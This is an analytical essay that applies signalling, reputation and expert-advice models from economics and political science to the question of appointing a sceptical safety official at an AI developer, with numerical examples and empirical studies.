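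### Nixon in China

Political scientists and economists illustrate the sceptic's advantage with the saying that only Nixon could go to China. President Nixon had a long anti-communist record, so when he opened relations with the People's Republic, few Americans could suspect him of acting out of sympathy for communism. In *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, Cukierman and Tommasi (1998) model such reversals by assuming that politicians know more than voters about what the situation requires, and that voters cannot tell whether a proposal reflects this knowledge or the politician's ideology.

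In one of the models in Cukierman and Tommasi's 1995 draft, a left-wing leader proposes a policy and the public votes on it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that circumstances call for a right-wing policy, a 20% chance that they call for a left-wing one, and a 60% chance that they call for neither. The leader proposes left-wing policies when circumstances call for them, but also in ordinary times, because he likes them. Voters who see such a proposal therefore think it only 25% likely that circumstances justify it (20 out of 80), and they reject it. He proposes a right-wing policy only when it is necessary, so voters believe him and accept it. They would reject the same proposal from a right-wing leader, because they would again see only a 25% chance that circumstances justified it.

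This result holds only if each kind of exceptional circumstance has a probability below one third. Otherwise, voters would accept even proposals that match the leader's ideology. The leader's leaning must also be strong enough to guide him in ordinary times, but not so strong that he ignores a real need for the opposite policy. A safety official must likewise be open to persuasion, since outsiders can learn nothing from someone who refuses every model. Big changes don't always need an unlikely leader. Cukierman and Tommasi mention Margaret Thatcher's privatisations, which were policies her supporters expected.

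They also describe the reverse of this result, which they compare to crying wolf. A left-wing leader cannot convince anyone when circumstances really do call for a left-wing policy. A safety official known for caution has the same difficulty with what may be her most important message. When she refuses a model that really is dangerous, outsiders may put the refusal down to her usual caution, and so may the leadership. In the numerical example from Letterie and Swank's model, a leadership that needed nobody's consent would ignore refusals from any adviser whose own value for a release was below 0 + ε, because she would refuse so many releases that the leadership thought worthwhile. A veto reduces this problem, because the official can then stop a release without convincing anyone.

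A sceptic's approval also has less effect when people disagree about values. *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China* (Cowen and Sutter, 1998) distinguishes issues that depend on information, where everyone might agree once they knew the facts, from issues that depend on values, where they would still disagree. Voters in the paper's model cannot tell which kind of issue they face, and a politician who acts against type can show them that the facts favour the policy. A sceptic who approves an AI model's release may convince people that the model is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. But someone who thinks no commercial product justifies even a small risk of catastrophe could accept the sceptic's reading of the tests and still oppose the release.

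### What people keep from each other

The reviewers discussed so far had full access to the evidence and reported their verdicts honestly. People who disagree are often less open with each other. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked what an expert can credibly tell a decision-maker who has slightly different goals and cannot check the expert's claims.

Suppose the leadership's ideal delay for a release is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 months. A safety official knows the ideal figure but would always like one month more. If the leadership believed any number she gave, she would add a month to the true figure. The leadership would learn to subtract it, she would add more, and soon the leadership could no longer rely on her exact numbers. She can still credibly report a range, but in this example she can say no more than whether the ideal delay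 is under or over three months.

The leadership would then wait 1.5 or 6.5 months, the middle of each range. If the right delay is exactly three months, the official would prefer four, which is equally far from both, so she has no reason to misreport whether the right delay is shorter or longer than three months. The range for the short delay is narrower, so the message that goes against her leaning is again the more precise one.

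The next table shows what happens as the divergence grows. Losses are averages in squared months, as in the first delegation model. With no advice, the leadership would wait five months and its loss would be 8.3.

| Extra delay the official wants | What she can credibly report | Loss if the leadership decides on her advice | Loss if she decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The exact delay | 0 | 0 |
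| 1 month | Under or over 3 months | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 months | Under or over 1 month | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| 3 months | Nothing | 8.3 | 9.0 |

This fits Crawford and Sobel's general finding that communication is more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar. Cukierman and Tommasi reconcile that finding with the Nixon effect, which seems to contradict it, by looking at each situation separately. A left-wing leader and the average voter usually want different things, but both want a right-wing policy when circumstances call strongly for one, and the leader's message is most informative then.

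The table also shows that the leadership does better to let a moderate critic decide than to ask for her advice and decide itself. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) reaches this conclusion more generally, provided the conflict is not too large relative to the leadership's uncertainty. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto over the expert's choice typically makes the leadership worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

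A critic can become less honest when the leader also consults an ally. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) considers a leader who can consult a like-minded ally who knows less, a biased adviser who knows more, or both. As the better-informed adviser becomes more biased, the leader may do best to drop the ally, because this keeps the better-informed adviser truthful. The usual reason in models of this kind is that an adviser who is the only source risks moving the decision further than she wants if she exaggerates. When the leader also listens to someone else, the adviser's report moves the decision less, so she can exaggerate more safely. If the better-informed adviser becomes even more biased, the leader drops her and goes back to the ally.

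The critic also has to get the information. In Adams and Ferreira's *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), a company's board advises and monitors the chief executive. If he tells the board more, he gets better advice, but the board can also monitor him more closely. A more independent board monitors harder, so he may tell it less, and shareholders can be better off with a board that is friendly to management.

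At an AI developer, most of what a safety official knows may come from the people she is supposed to examine. If they hid enough bad results to raise the strict reviewer's approval rate for unsafe models from 2% to 20%, her approval would raise the probability that a model is safe to only about 88%, not far above the friendly reviewer's 82%. Outsiders who knew her reputation but not what she had been shown would still put it at 99%. A well-known sceptic could then do more harm than an unknown reviewer, because people would trust her approval more. If the leadership needs her consent, she can protect herself by withholding it until they show her everything.

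### Why a dissenter may look harder

A safety official usually has to gather evidence, by ordering tests or pressing engineers for an explanation, and disagreeing with her leadership can make her more willing to do so. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show why in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*. Roughly, when two people start with different beliefs, each expects informative evidence to bring the other closer to their own view.

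For example, a chief executive might think a model is 90% likely to be safe, while the safety official thinks it is 50% likely. They could run a test that 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones would pass. A pass would raise the executive's belief to 98%, and a failure would lower it to 53%. The executive thinks a pass is 83% likely, so he expects his belief to stay at 90% on average. The official thinks a pass is only 55% likely, so she expects the test to lower his belief to about 77% on average. An official who also started at 90% would expect no change on average, and would have less reason to run the test.

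Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, build a theory of advice on this effect. Their adviser wants the same outcome as the decision-maker but starts with a different opinion about the facts. She works harder partly because she expects to persuade, and partly to avoid what they call prejudice. If she reports finding nothing, the decision-maker will suspect her of hiding evidence against her own view and will move further from that view. The drawback is that she may in fact hide such evidence. A safety official who expected danger, for example, might say little about a reassuring result.

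They find that the best adviser disagrees at least slightly with the decision-maker, provided the decision-maker can choose from a wide range of candidates. In their 2009 summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they explain that a slight disagreement gives the adviser a noticeable reason to work harder, while the amount of information she withholds is negligible. The case for an outspoken critic is weaker, because she would withhold more.

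The theory and the commitment argument lead to conflicting conclusions about who should decide. Che and Kartik find that the decision-maker must keep the final say, because an adviser who can impose her opinion may stop looking for evidence. Rogoff's central banker is useful only if she can act on her own view. Dessein also favours handing over the decision, but his expert already knows the facts, whereas Che and Kartik's adviser has to find them. An official who must commission new tests is more like Che and Kartik's adviser. One compromise would be to give her a veto but require her to publish her reasons, so that she would still have to persuade somebody.

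Another way to use disagreement is to appoint people to argue opposite sides. In Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999), a decision-maker needs evidence for and against a change but can reward investigators only according to the final decision. A neutral investigator who has found a strong argument for one side has little reason to look for one on the other, because if she finds it, the two cancel out, the status quo continues, and she appears to have done nothing. Two advocates, each rewarded if their own side wins, will both keep looking. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of this model, finds that people who already favour a side cost less to hire as advocates than impartial people.

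A developer's product teams already advocate for release because their products depend on it. A sceptical safety official provides the missing opposition, and on this argument a neutral reviewer would be a poor substitute. But adding advocates does not always give the decision-maker more information. Kartik and colleagues find that when disclosing checkable evidence is burdensome, each person may disclose less because they expect others to do it, which can leave the decision-maker worse off.

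### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

An organisation might try to get these benefits without appointing a real critic by asking a loyal colleague to argue against the plan. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her collaborators tested whether such a devil's advocate works as well as someone who sincerely disagrees. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), an excerpt from her book, describes one of the experiments. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a case and exchanged arguments with people they believed to be other participants, whose arguments the experimenters had written in advance.

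On the first ballot, each participant learned that two of the others shared her preference for low compensation. In one condition, a third person also agreed. In the other conditions, this person argued for high compensation, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Both kinds of dissenter used identical arguments, so any difference in their effect came from what participants believed about the speaker. Participants then wrote down their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted these thoughts and recorded whether each was the participant's own or paraphrased from something she had read. The devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more reasons for their original position.

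That study left the devil's advocate's real opinion unknown, so participants might have discounted the arguments because they assumed the speaker privately agreed with them. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) therefore compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion matched the assigned role, one whose real opinion contradicted it, and one whose real opinion nobody knew. It also measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. The authentic dissenter did better than all three, even the devil's advocate who held the assigned view, which suggests that the role itself weakens the arguments.

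Nemeth's explanation, in the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that a person who really believes something different makes others think, but nobody can properly argue with someone who is only pretending. She also said that a single person who challenges a unanimous majority frees others to disagree, even if the challenger is wrong.

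These experiments are only modest evidence about safety officials. A compensation case has no correct answer, so the first experiment could show that people thought differently but not that they judged better. The participants also weren't colleagues with careers to protect, and a real dissenter in a company may irritate people for years. Both studies come from Nemeth's group, so an independent replication would be valuable, preferably on a technical question with a known answer.

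Assigned dissent may still be useful where no real dissenter is available. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, compares devil's advocacy with dialectic inquiry, in which a group debates opposing plans. Of the 25 groups given a complex planning task, those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans. Both methods rely on assigned roles, so the result does not show how either compares with real disagreement.

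Outsiders also learn less from a devil's advocate's approval than from a strict reviewer's. The strict reviewer would have refused most unsafe models on her own judgement, so her approval is evidence that this one is safe. If a colleague argues against a release only because they were told to, their later vote for it is not evidence of safety.

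## What the appointment reveals about the leadership

Outsiders cannot see how seriously a leadership takes safety, but they can infer something about it from whom the leadership appoints, even before the official has approved or refused anything. If a careless leadership would have had too much to lose by choosing that person, the appointment is evidence that this leadership is not careless.

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) shows when this kind of inference works. In his example, workers in one group are worth 1 to an employer and workers in another are worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers would have only 0.5 left after paying for that education, so they take the lower wage. More productive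 workers would have 1.25 left, so they study. The employer's rule therefore identifies the more productive workers even if education teaches nobody anything useful. If education cost both groups the same, all workers would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

### When a careless leadership would decline

Suppose a developer's leadership is either committed, meaning that it wants to hold back dangerous models, or uncommitted, meaning that it wants to release them anyway. It can appoint a critic before its next release. Let q be the chance that the critic objects to the release and a the chance that her objection binds. Let B be what the leadership gains if outsiders believe it is committed, and C what a blocked release costs it. The appointment separates the two kinds if

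a·q·C(committed) < B < a·q·C(uncommitted)

The committed leadership then finds the appointment worthwhile and the uncommitted one does not.

Suppose B is 10, and that when the critic blocks a release, a committed leadership loses 12 and an uncommitted one loses 60. The committed leadership loses less because it would have had its own doubts about many of the models the critic blocks. The table shows the results for different critics.

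| Chance she objects (q) | Chance it binds (a) | Expected cost if committed | Expected cost if uncommitted | Who appoints her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.2 | 6.0 | Both |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 7.2 | Both |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 10.8 | Only the committed |
| 0.3 | 1 | 3.6 | 18.0 | Only the committed |
| 0.9 | 1 | 10.8 | 54.0 | Neither |

Appointing a critic who objects 30% of the time distinguishes a committed leadership from an uncommitted one only if her objections bind at least 56% of the time. Appointing one who objects 10% of the time never does, because the uncommitted leadership would lose only 6 even if she had a full veto. If a critic objects 90% of the time and has a full veto, even the committed leadership turns her down, so outsiders would be wrong to take this as a sign of carelessness.

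In this calculation only the product of q and a matters, and it must lie between one sixth and five sixths. A fierce critic whose objections bind a third of the time would therefore do as well as a moderate one with a veto. The moderate is still preferable, because if only some objections bind, the leadership probably chooses which ones. An uncommitted leadership will give way on the releases it cares about least, so it loses less than the formula implies.

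The other reason is that a moderate critic's objections depend on what the developer does. Suppose she objects to 10% of the releases that a committed leadership proposes and 50% of those that an uncommitted one proposes. If she has a full veto, only a committed leadership would appoint her, even if both kinds lose 30 when a release is blocked, because the expected loss is 3 for the committed leadership and 15 for the uncommitted one. If she objected to 90% of releases from either kind, each would have an expected loss of 27, and neither would appoint her.

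A stronger signal than necessary is wasteful. Spence found that raising the education requirement, within the range that still distinguishes productive workers, leaves those workers worse off and gives employers no new information. The same applies here if outsiders give a developer credit in proportion to how likely they think it is to be committed. If half of all leaderships are committed and none can signal, each gets a credit of 5. When the product of q and a is just above one sixth, the committed leadership gets 10 and gives up about 2, for a net of 8. When the product is one half, it gives up 6 and nets only 4, so it would have been better off if nobody could signal. Outsiders might still want the critic to have that much authority because it restrains the leadership, but they would learn nothing more about the leadership's intentions.

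The gain from being believed depends on the audience. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), an earlier study of how AI companies show good intentions, makes the general point that what a signal means depends on its role in a wider system of companies, workers and governments. Rival developers may be the most valuable audience. In the newsletter *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) describes a game-theoretic paper, *Racing to Ruin*, which finds that competing AI firms could slow down together if they had trust and transparency. If being believed also persuaded rivals to slow down, B might be 30 instead of 10. An uncommitted leadership would then put up with much more to look committed, and the product of q and a would have to exceed one half.

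The two kinds of leadership may also gain different amounts from being believed. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that an aggressive state gains more from seeming restrained than a restrained one does, because it also gets the chance to exploit its advantage later. An uncommitted developer might likewise gain more from avoiding regulation, since regulation would stop more of what it wants to do. In the example, if being believed is worth five times as much to the uncommitted leadership, this exactly cancels the fivefold difference in how much a blocked release hurts each leadership, and no combination of q and a separates the two.

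### Four ways to pay for a signal

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the theory of costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They follow the political scientist Kai Quek in distinguishing four kinds of cost. His *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) derives these from two questions: whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the amount depends on what the sender does afterward. An appointment can involve all four.

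| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example from *Decoding Intentions* | Counterpart in a safety appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test AI models | The scandal if the leadership dismisses the official |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities | Passing over a loyal candidate |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Long-term verification of AI systems | Running the official's department year after year |
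| Reducible | Now, but it can recover the cost by keeping its word | More interpretable AI models | Building tests that pay off if the developer acts on the results |

If the official is moderate, blocked releases, which are the leadership's loss in the separating condition, resemble tied hands, because a leadership that proposes only well-tested models will rarely face an objection. If she objects to everything, they are closer to installments. Either way, the leadership can end these losses by dismissing her. Quek points out that installments a sender can stop may need tied hands to back them up. An appointment the leadership can quietly reverse is therefore a much weaker signal than the same appointment with removal protection.

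*Decoding Intentions* compared two signals from AI developers. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it published a "system card" describing the model's risks and how the company had handled them. Anthropic delayed its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. The report classed the delay as an installment cost, because Anthropic gave up possible revenue that it could not recover, and described it as the more successful signal. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and the comparison led to a dispute there.

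Delaying a release separates careful companies from careless ones better than publishing a long document does, because a careless company could also publish the document but would find it harder to give up months of sales. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic gave selected technology partners access so that defenders could prepare first. Holding the model back cost Anthropic sales, which makes it a stronger signal than the card alone. But a company that cared only about lawsuits and its reputation might have done the same with a model that dangerous. To learn about a leadership's intentions, outsiders would have to look at cases where caution and self-interest clearly conflicted.

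Most developers' public commitments tie their hands instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises particular safeguards once a model reaches a given level of capability. The developer gives up little until then. Patell and Guest's main worry about tied hands is that the reward for breaking a promise may by then have grown larger than the penalty. They are writing about states, but a developer that would hold back an ordinary product to protect its reputation may still release one that would put it far ahead of its rivals.

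They add that intentions change, either because new people take over or because the same people come to want different things. In the theory, a sender's type is fixed, so one costly act can reveal it. A critic's appointment is evidence about the leadership that appointed her, but much weaker evidence about a leadership that has since replaced its chief executive or come under pressure from new investors.

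Patell and Guest expect that appointing people with a record of restraint to military and political posts would be weak on its own, because outsiders may not be able to see the appointees' convictions. More speculatively, they propose escrow, in which a third party holds valuable assets that the government loses if it breaks its commitment. A developer could copy this by depositing money that it would forfeit if it overruled or dismissed its safety official within, say, five years. The deposit would be a reducible cost, since the developer would get it back by keeping its word. It would be difficult to choose a sum large enough to matter to a company that expects enormous profits.

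People may not respond to costly signals as the theory predicts. Quek tested the four kinds on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Participants read about a country threatening war over territory and judged whether it would carry out the threat. The signal had either no cost or a cost of 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made the threat more believable only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. The countries had no names, histories or allies, so the experiment isolates the effect of cost but gives little evidence about audiences who already have an opinion of the sender.

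In Quek's earlier experiment, *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), participants played both sides of a game. Those with stronger resolve were more likely to pay for a signal, as the theory predicts, but their opponents were just as likely to give way whether or not they received one. By contrast, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected how members of Israel's parliament and the public judged a leader's resolve. The results may differ because it is easier to call a signal convincing than to act on it. A developer that appoints a critic may therefore accept the drawbacks without gaining much trust.

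### What lenders infer from a finance minister

The best evidence on appointments as signals comes from government debt. In *When Technocratic Appointments Signal Credibility*, Alexiadou, Spaniel and Gunaydin (2022) ask why investors should care who becomes finance minister when the prime minister can dismiss that person overnight. They argue that the prime minister gives something up by appointing a technocrat, whom they define as an economist who has never held elected office. A finance minister from the governing party would do more to keep the party united and win votes in parliament.

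Suppose a party loyalist is worth 5 to any prime minister, while lower interest rates are worth 8 to one who is determined to repay the country's debts and 3 to one who is not. If investors reward the appointment of a technocrat with lower rates, only the determined prime minister will appoint one. Both kinds of prime minister would give up the same loyalist, so they differ only in what they gain, whereas the two AI leaderships differed only in what they gave up. In this model, the appointment reveals the prime minister's determination even if the technocrat has no protected authority or strict views of her own, because the sacrifice lies in passing over the loyalist.

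A test of this covered 283 appointments of finance ministers in 21 European democracies between 1991 and 2012. For each, it compared the government's borrowing costs with what earlier market behaviour would have predicted. During financial crises, appointing a technocrat lowered this "abnormal" yield by about 1% over seven days, and most of the effect remained after six months. When the appointment came in a reshuffle, which investors were less likely to have anticipated, the drop was 1.8%. Appointing elected politicians who were also economists had no detectable effect, so investors seem to have rewarded distance from party politics rather than expertise.

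The crisis results rest on only about 50 appointments, and the data cannot fully separate the effect of the signal from the effect of the policies that investors expected the minister to follow. A prime minister who appoints a technocrat may also be preparing spending cuts that investors have heard about. Still, the result is a reason not to dismiss every appointment without formal power, and to ask what the leadership gave up by not choosing an ally. That could be a lot for a board seat with a vote, but it would be close to nothing for an advisory post that no ally wanted.

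### Appointments made under pressure

Organisations often appoint a critic after a scandal or when a government threatens to act, and this pressure makes the appointment less informative. Suppose that either leadership would lose an extra 10 by refusing to appoint a critic, perhaps through hostile hearings. Appointing one now brings the uncommitted leadership a total benefit of 20. If the critic objects 30% of the time and has a full veto, its expected loss from blocked releases is 18, so it appoints her. Without the pressure, the same appointment would have distinguished a committed leadership from an uncommitted one. If refusing meant an extra loss of 50 or more, no appointment could distinguish them.

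Outsiders learn little from an action that every organisation in the same position takes. From 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 leading AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) records that one of these included empowering internal trust and safety teams. Outsiders could judge which companies meant it by what each then did with its team, but not by the promise itself, since all 15 had made it.

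Technocratic finance ministers reassured investors most when governments were under the greatest strain, which might seem to contradict this. *From Crisis to Technocracy* (Comedini, 2025) finds that of twelve eurozone countries, only Greece, Italy and Portugal, the ones worst hit by the debt crisis, turned to technocratic appointments. But a crisis draws lenders' attention without forcing every prime minister to choose a technocrat. When Greece's prime minister, Antonis Samaras, appointed the economics professor Yiannis Stournaras in 2012, senior ministers disliked the choice and a junior minister resigned. Lenders could see that the appointment had caused Samaras political trouble at home. An outsider judging a developer's appointment could look for similar signs, such as objections from the product teams or from investors.

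Pressure to appoint a critic can still be worthwhile even when it means the appointment reveals little about the leadership. If a regulator forces every developer to appoint a critic with a veto, it can no longer tell which of them would have done so willingly, but the veto restrains them all.

The leadership may respond to pressure by handing over authority and then choosing a friendlier person to hold it. Lambert, Kokas and Michaelides (2025) find this pattern in central banks. Many countries have passed reforms since the 1980s to protect central banks from political interference, but appointments of governors became more politically motivated, particularly after those reforms. Politically motivated appointments were also associated with less independence in practice and worse economic results. In terms of the separating condition, the reforms raised a and governments lowered q. A company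 that announces new powers for its safety committee may likewise choose a friendlier member when it next fills a seat.

### Publicity and borrowed reputations

A more cynical explanation is that the appointment is advertising. Critics have said the same of safety policies. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself and is now dropping it. She also says that the company's first safety policy prioritized distant catastrophes over the harm that current AI can do. The same suspicion applies to appointments, because hiring a well-known critic who cannot stop anything can make a company look responsible and costs it only a salary.

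Publicity alone doesn't show that an appointment is insincere. A signal works only if outsiders notice it, so a leadership committed to safety would also put out a press release. Anyone who calls the appointment insincere has to argue that the post has too little power to deter an uncommitted leadership from giving it to a critic. If half of all leaderships are committed, and all of those appoint critics but only 40% of the uncommitted ones do, an appointment raises the chance that a leadership is committed from 50% to 71%. If all the uncommitted ones appoint critics too, the chance stays at 50%.

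Outsiders may learn more from the critic's decision to accept the job, because she has probably seen its terms. Suppose she would accept 80% of posts with real authority and 40% of cosmetic ones. If outsiders initially thought the two equally likely, her acceptance should raise their estimate that the authority is real from 50% to 67%. But she may have misunderstood the terms, or believe that a critic with little authority inside the company is better than none. Outsiders who take her acceptance as an endorsement would then be trusting the company because of a reputation she earned elsewhere.

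They may also lose her as a source. A researcher who used to criticise a developer in public may owe it confidentiality once she joins, so her silence could mean that she is satisfied or that she is not allowed to speak. She can help protect against this by declining to vouch for the company, as Christiano in effect did when he joined OpenAI's board.

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that not all signals are intentional and that companies may see the costs of a signal differently from governments. A leadership might appoint a critic because she was the best candidate, while outsiders take the appointment as a signal. It might also consider her a serious constraint, while a regulator who has seen other advisory boards set up and dissolved thinks she is there for show.

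### How a cosmetic appointee can gain influence

Defenders of such appointments can reply that a critic hired for show may still gain power. If outsiders trust the company partly because she is there, it risks losing that trust if she leaves. The Turkish prime minister Bülent Ecevit appointed Kemal Derviş as finance minister during the financial crisis of 2001, which Alexiadou and colleagues cite as an example of a leader putting access to credit ahead of political friends. Derviş then replaced all the political appointees who ran the state telephone company, despite open conflict with the minister whose party had controlled it. He was hardly a cosmetic appointee, but his case shows how much a minister without a political base can do when the government needs the confidence he brings.

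The critic's influence is limited. In the running example, the leadership would lose roughly 10, the value of being believed, if she resigned in protest. It would therefore accept three more weeks of testing, a loss of 6, to keep her. But an uncommitted leadership would not give up a release worth 60, so her threat to resign fails in the disputes that matter most, unless the company has come to depend on her far more than it expected.

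She can also resign only once, and her resignation will hurt the company only if people learn why she left. A confidentiality agreement could take away most of her influence before she starts. Without one, a careless leadership that thought ahead would see some risk even in a cosmetic appointment, and the more it publicized her appointment, the more her departure would hurt the company.

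## Checking whether the appointee really disagrees

Outsiders have to infer an appointee's preferences from her track record and from her money and friendships.

The leadership often knows the appointee better than outsiders do, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether she really disagrees. Suppose ten candidates look equally strict on paper. A leadership that has worked with all ten can choose the one it expects to give way most easily. Outsiders should therefore assume that the appointee is somewhat friendlier to the leadership than a typical person with her record. A more detailed public record leaves the leadership less room for this kind of selection.

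### What a record can show

A piece of evidence is useful if strict candidates are much more likely to produce it than friendly ones. Suppose 90% of strict candidates and 60% of friendly ones have given speeches about the dangers of AI. If the two kinds are equally common, a speech only raises the probability that a candidate is strict from 50% to 60%. Now suppose 10% of strict candidates and 1% of friendly ones have resigned from a job over safety. A resignation raises the probability to 91%. If a candidate has never resigned, the probability falls only slightly, to about 48%, because most strict candidates haven't resigned either.

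An appointee's statements of disagreement are weak evidence because she risks little by making them, especially if she hopes to get the job. They are stronger evidence if she made them before the post existed, or to an employer who did not want to hear them. Ten speeches making the same argument to sympathetic audiences are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

A numerical forecast, such as the estimates of AI risk that Christiano published before joining OpenAI's board, is harder to reinterpret later. But it shows only how someone judges the facts, not what she values, so outsiders would learn more if a candidate also said how much risk she would accept and for what benefit.

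Votes reflect both judgement and values, but they also depend on what the committee was deciding. A member who persuades her colleagues to add safeguards to a release and then votes for it will look like a supporter of the original plan.

Resigning is usually a sacrifice, but people also leave because of quarrels, exhaustion or a better offer, and may later give a more principled reason. Someone who resigns over safety has shown that she will not put up with certain decisions, but not that she can stay and get them changed.

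An official's finances can reveal a motive to agree with the leadership, for example if she owns shares that would rise in value after a release. Owning no shares is weaker evidence of independence, because she may still hope that the company will fund her research or give her a better job.

### Newcomers who pose as strict

A new official may have a reason to act more strictly than she would like, so what she does in office may not be a more reliable guide to her views than what she said beforehand. Backus and Driffill (1985) studied this problem in *Inflation and Reputation*, for a government that wants the public to expect low inflation. The public does not know the government's preferences, and a government that inflates reveals that it is soft on inflation. Driffill explains in *Macroeconomic Policy Games with Incomplete Information* that this uncertainty can give a government an incentive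 to keep inflation at zero for most of the game, even if nothing formally binds it.

A two-year example shows how this works. A tough central banker never allows inflation. A soft one has the following loss in each year, where π is inflation and πe is the inflation the public expected:

π² − 2(π − πe)

In the second year, the soft banker has no reputation left to protect, so he chooses inflation of 1. If he also inflated in the first year, the public expects this, and his second-year loss is 1. If he kept inflation at zero by posing as tough, the public may still believe with probability p that he is tough. It then expects inflation of 1 − p, and his second-year loss is 1 − 2p. Posing therefore lowers his second-year loss by 2p, but it raises his first-year loss by 1 because he gives up the gain from surprising the public. He will always pose if p is at least one half.

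If the public initially thinks there is only a 20% chance that the banker is tough, a banker who is not tough poses as tough a quarter of the time. If he always posed, the public would learn nothing from a year without inflation, and posing would not be worthwhile. If he never posed, the public would take a year without inflation as proof that he was tough, and he would gain by posing. When he poses a quarter of the time, a year without inflation raises the public's estimate from 20% to 50%, and he does equally well whether or not he poses.

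A longer term strengthens his incentive to pose as tough. In this example, he is certain to pose at the start if the public's initial probability that he is tough is high enough, and each extra year halves that threshold. With a six-year term, he would begin by posing even if the public saw only a 3% chance that he was tough. The public would learn nothing from his first year, because a tough banker would have done the same.

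Rogoff (1986), in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, explains that these results depend on why the banker is tough. In the example, he is unable to inflate. If he instead just dislikes inflation more than a soft banker does, he may be able to prove it. John Vickers showed that such a banker can push prices down for a while, which a soft banker may find too painful to imitate. Similarly, a strict safety official could refuse an early release that a friendly official would be unwilling to block just to seem strict.

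Rogoff also doubts that policymakers often stop caring about their reputation at a known date. If a chair of the US Federal Reserve turns out to be soft, the public may expect the next one to be soft too, so a chair who cares about the country has a reason to protect the institution's reputation to the end. A safety official may also want a good reputation to help her get her next job, which could keep her posing longer than the simple model implies.

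The public's initial belief strongly affects the predictions, but Rogoff points out that the theory does not explain where that belief comes from. For a safety official, it would presumably come from her earlier record and what outsiders think of the people who appointed her.

A central banker in these models wants to impress the public, but a safety official may also want to impress the leadership, which could promote or dismiss her. She might then hide her strictness at first. *First Impressions Matter* (Hansen and McMahon, 2016) cites a study of the Federal Reserve in which the presidents of its regional banks took a stricter line on inflation towards the end of their tenure. The study's explanation was that the chair's push for consensus had kept them from expressing their real views earlier. So a newcomer's early record could make her look either stricter or more lenient than she is,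 depending on whom she most needs to please.

### A test at the Bank of England

Hansen and McMahon tested the reputation theory on the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets British interest rates. The committee has nine members, five from the Bank's staff and four from outside, and the Bank publishes how each member votes. The data cover 1,246 votes by 27 members at 142 monthly meetings between June 1997 and March 2009. At least one member disagreed with the majority at 64% of the meetings.

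In the model, each member votes for the higher of two interest rates if the evidence of inflationary pressure is above a personal cut-off. New members have an extra reason to vote for the higher rate, because doing so makes the public expect less inflation. The model therefore predicts that every member's cut-off will rise with time on the committee, and that it will rise more for members who are more tolerant of inflation, since they care more about output and so gain more from lower expectations.

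Hansen and McMahon treated a member's first 18 meetings as the newcomer period and compared each member's votes during and after that period, allowing for what the rest of the committee did at the same meeting. After the newcomer period, members were 9.2 percentage points less likely to vote for the higher rate and 16 points more likely to dissent. Most of the shift towards lower rates seems to have come after about a year, with no significant change later.

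This shift alone does not prove that newcomers were posing, because a member who favours high rates might also vote for them less often as she gets better at reading the economy and relies less on her leanings. Hansen and McMahon therefore estimated skill and cut-offs separately. Skill hardly changed, but the average cut-off rose from odds of 0.87 to 3.17. A typical newcomer voted for the higher rate once she thought inflationary pressure was about 47% likely, while a typical veteran waited until it was about 76% likely.

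The evidence that members generally became less strict is firmer than the evidence for the second prediction, that the more tolerant members would change most. When Hansen and McMahon divided members according to their votes as veterans, the cut-off rose from 0.33 to 1.58 in the stricter group and from 1.52 to 11.22 in the more tolerant one. Converted to probabilities, however, these are increases of about 36 and 31 percentage points, so the tolerant group did not change more. With a measure based on all of a member's votes, the increases are about 17 points for the stricter group and 24 for the tolerant one, as predicted. Sorting members by their later votes may also exaggerate how much the tolerant group loosened.

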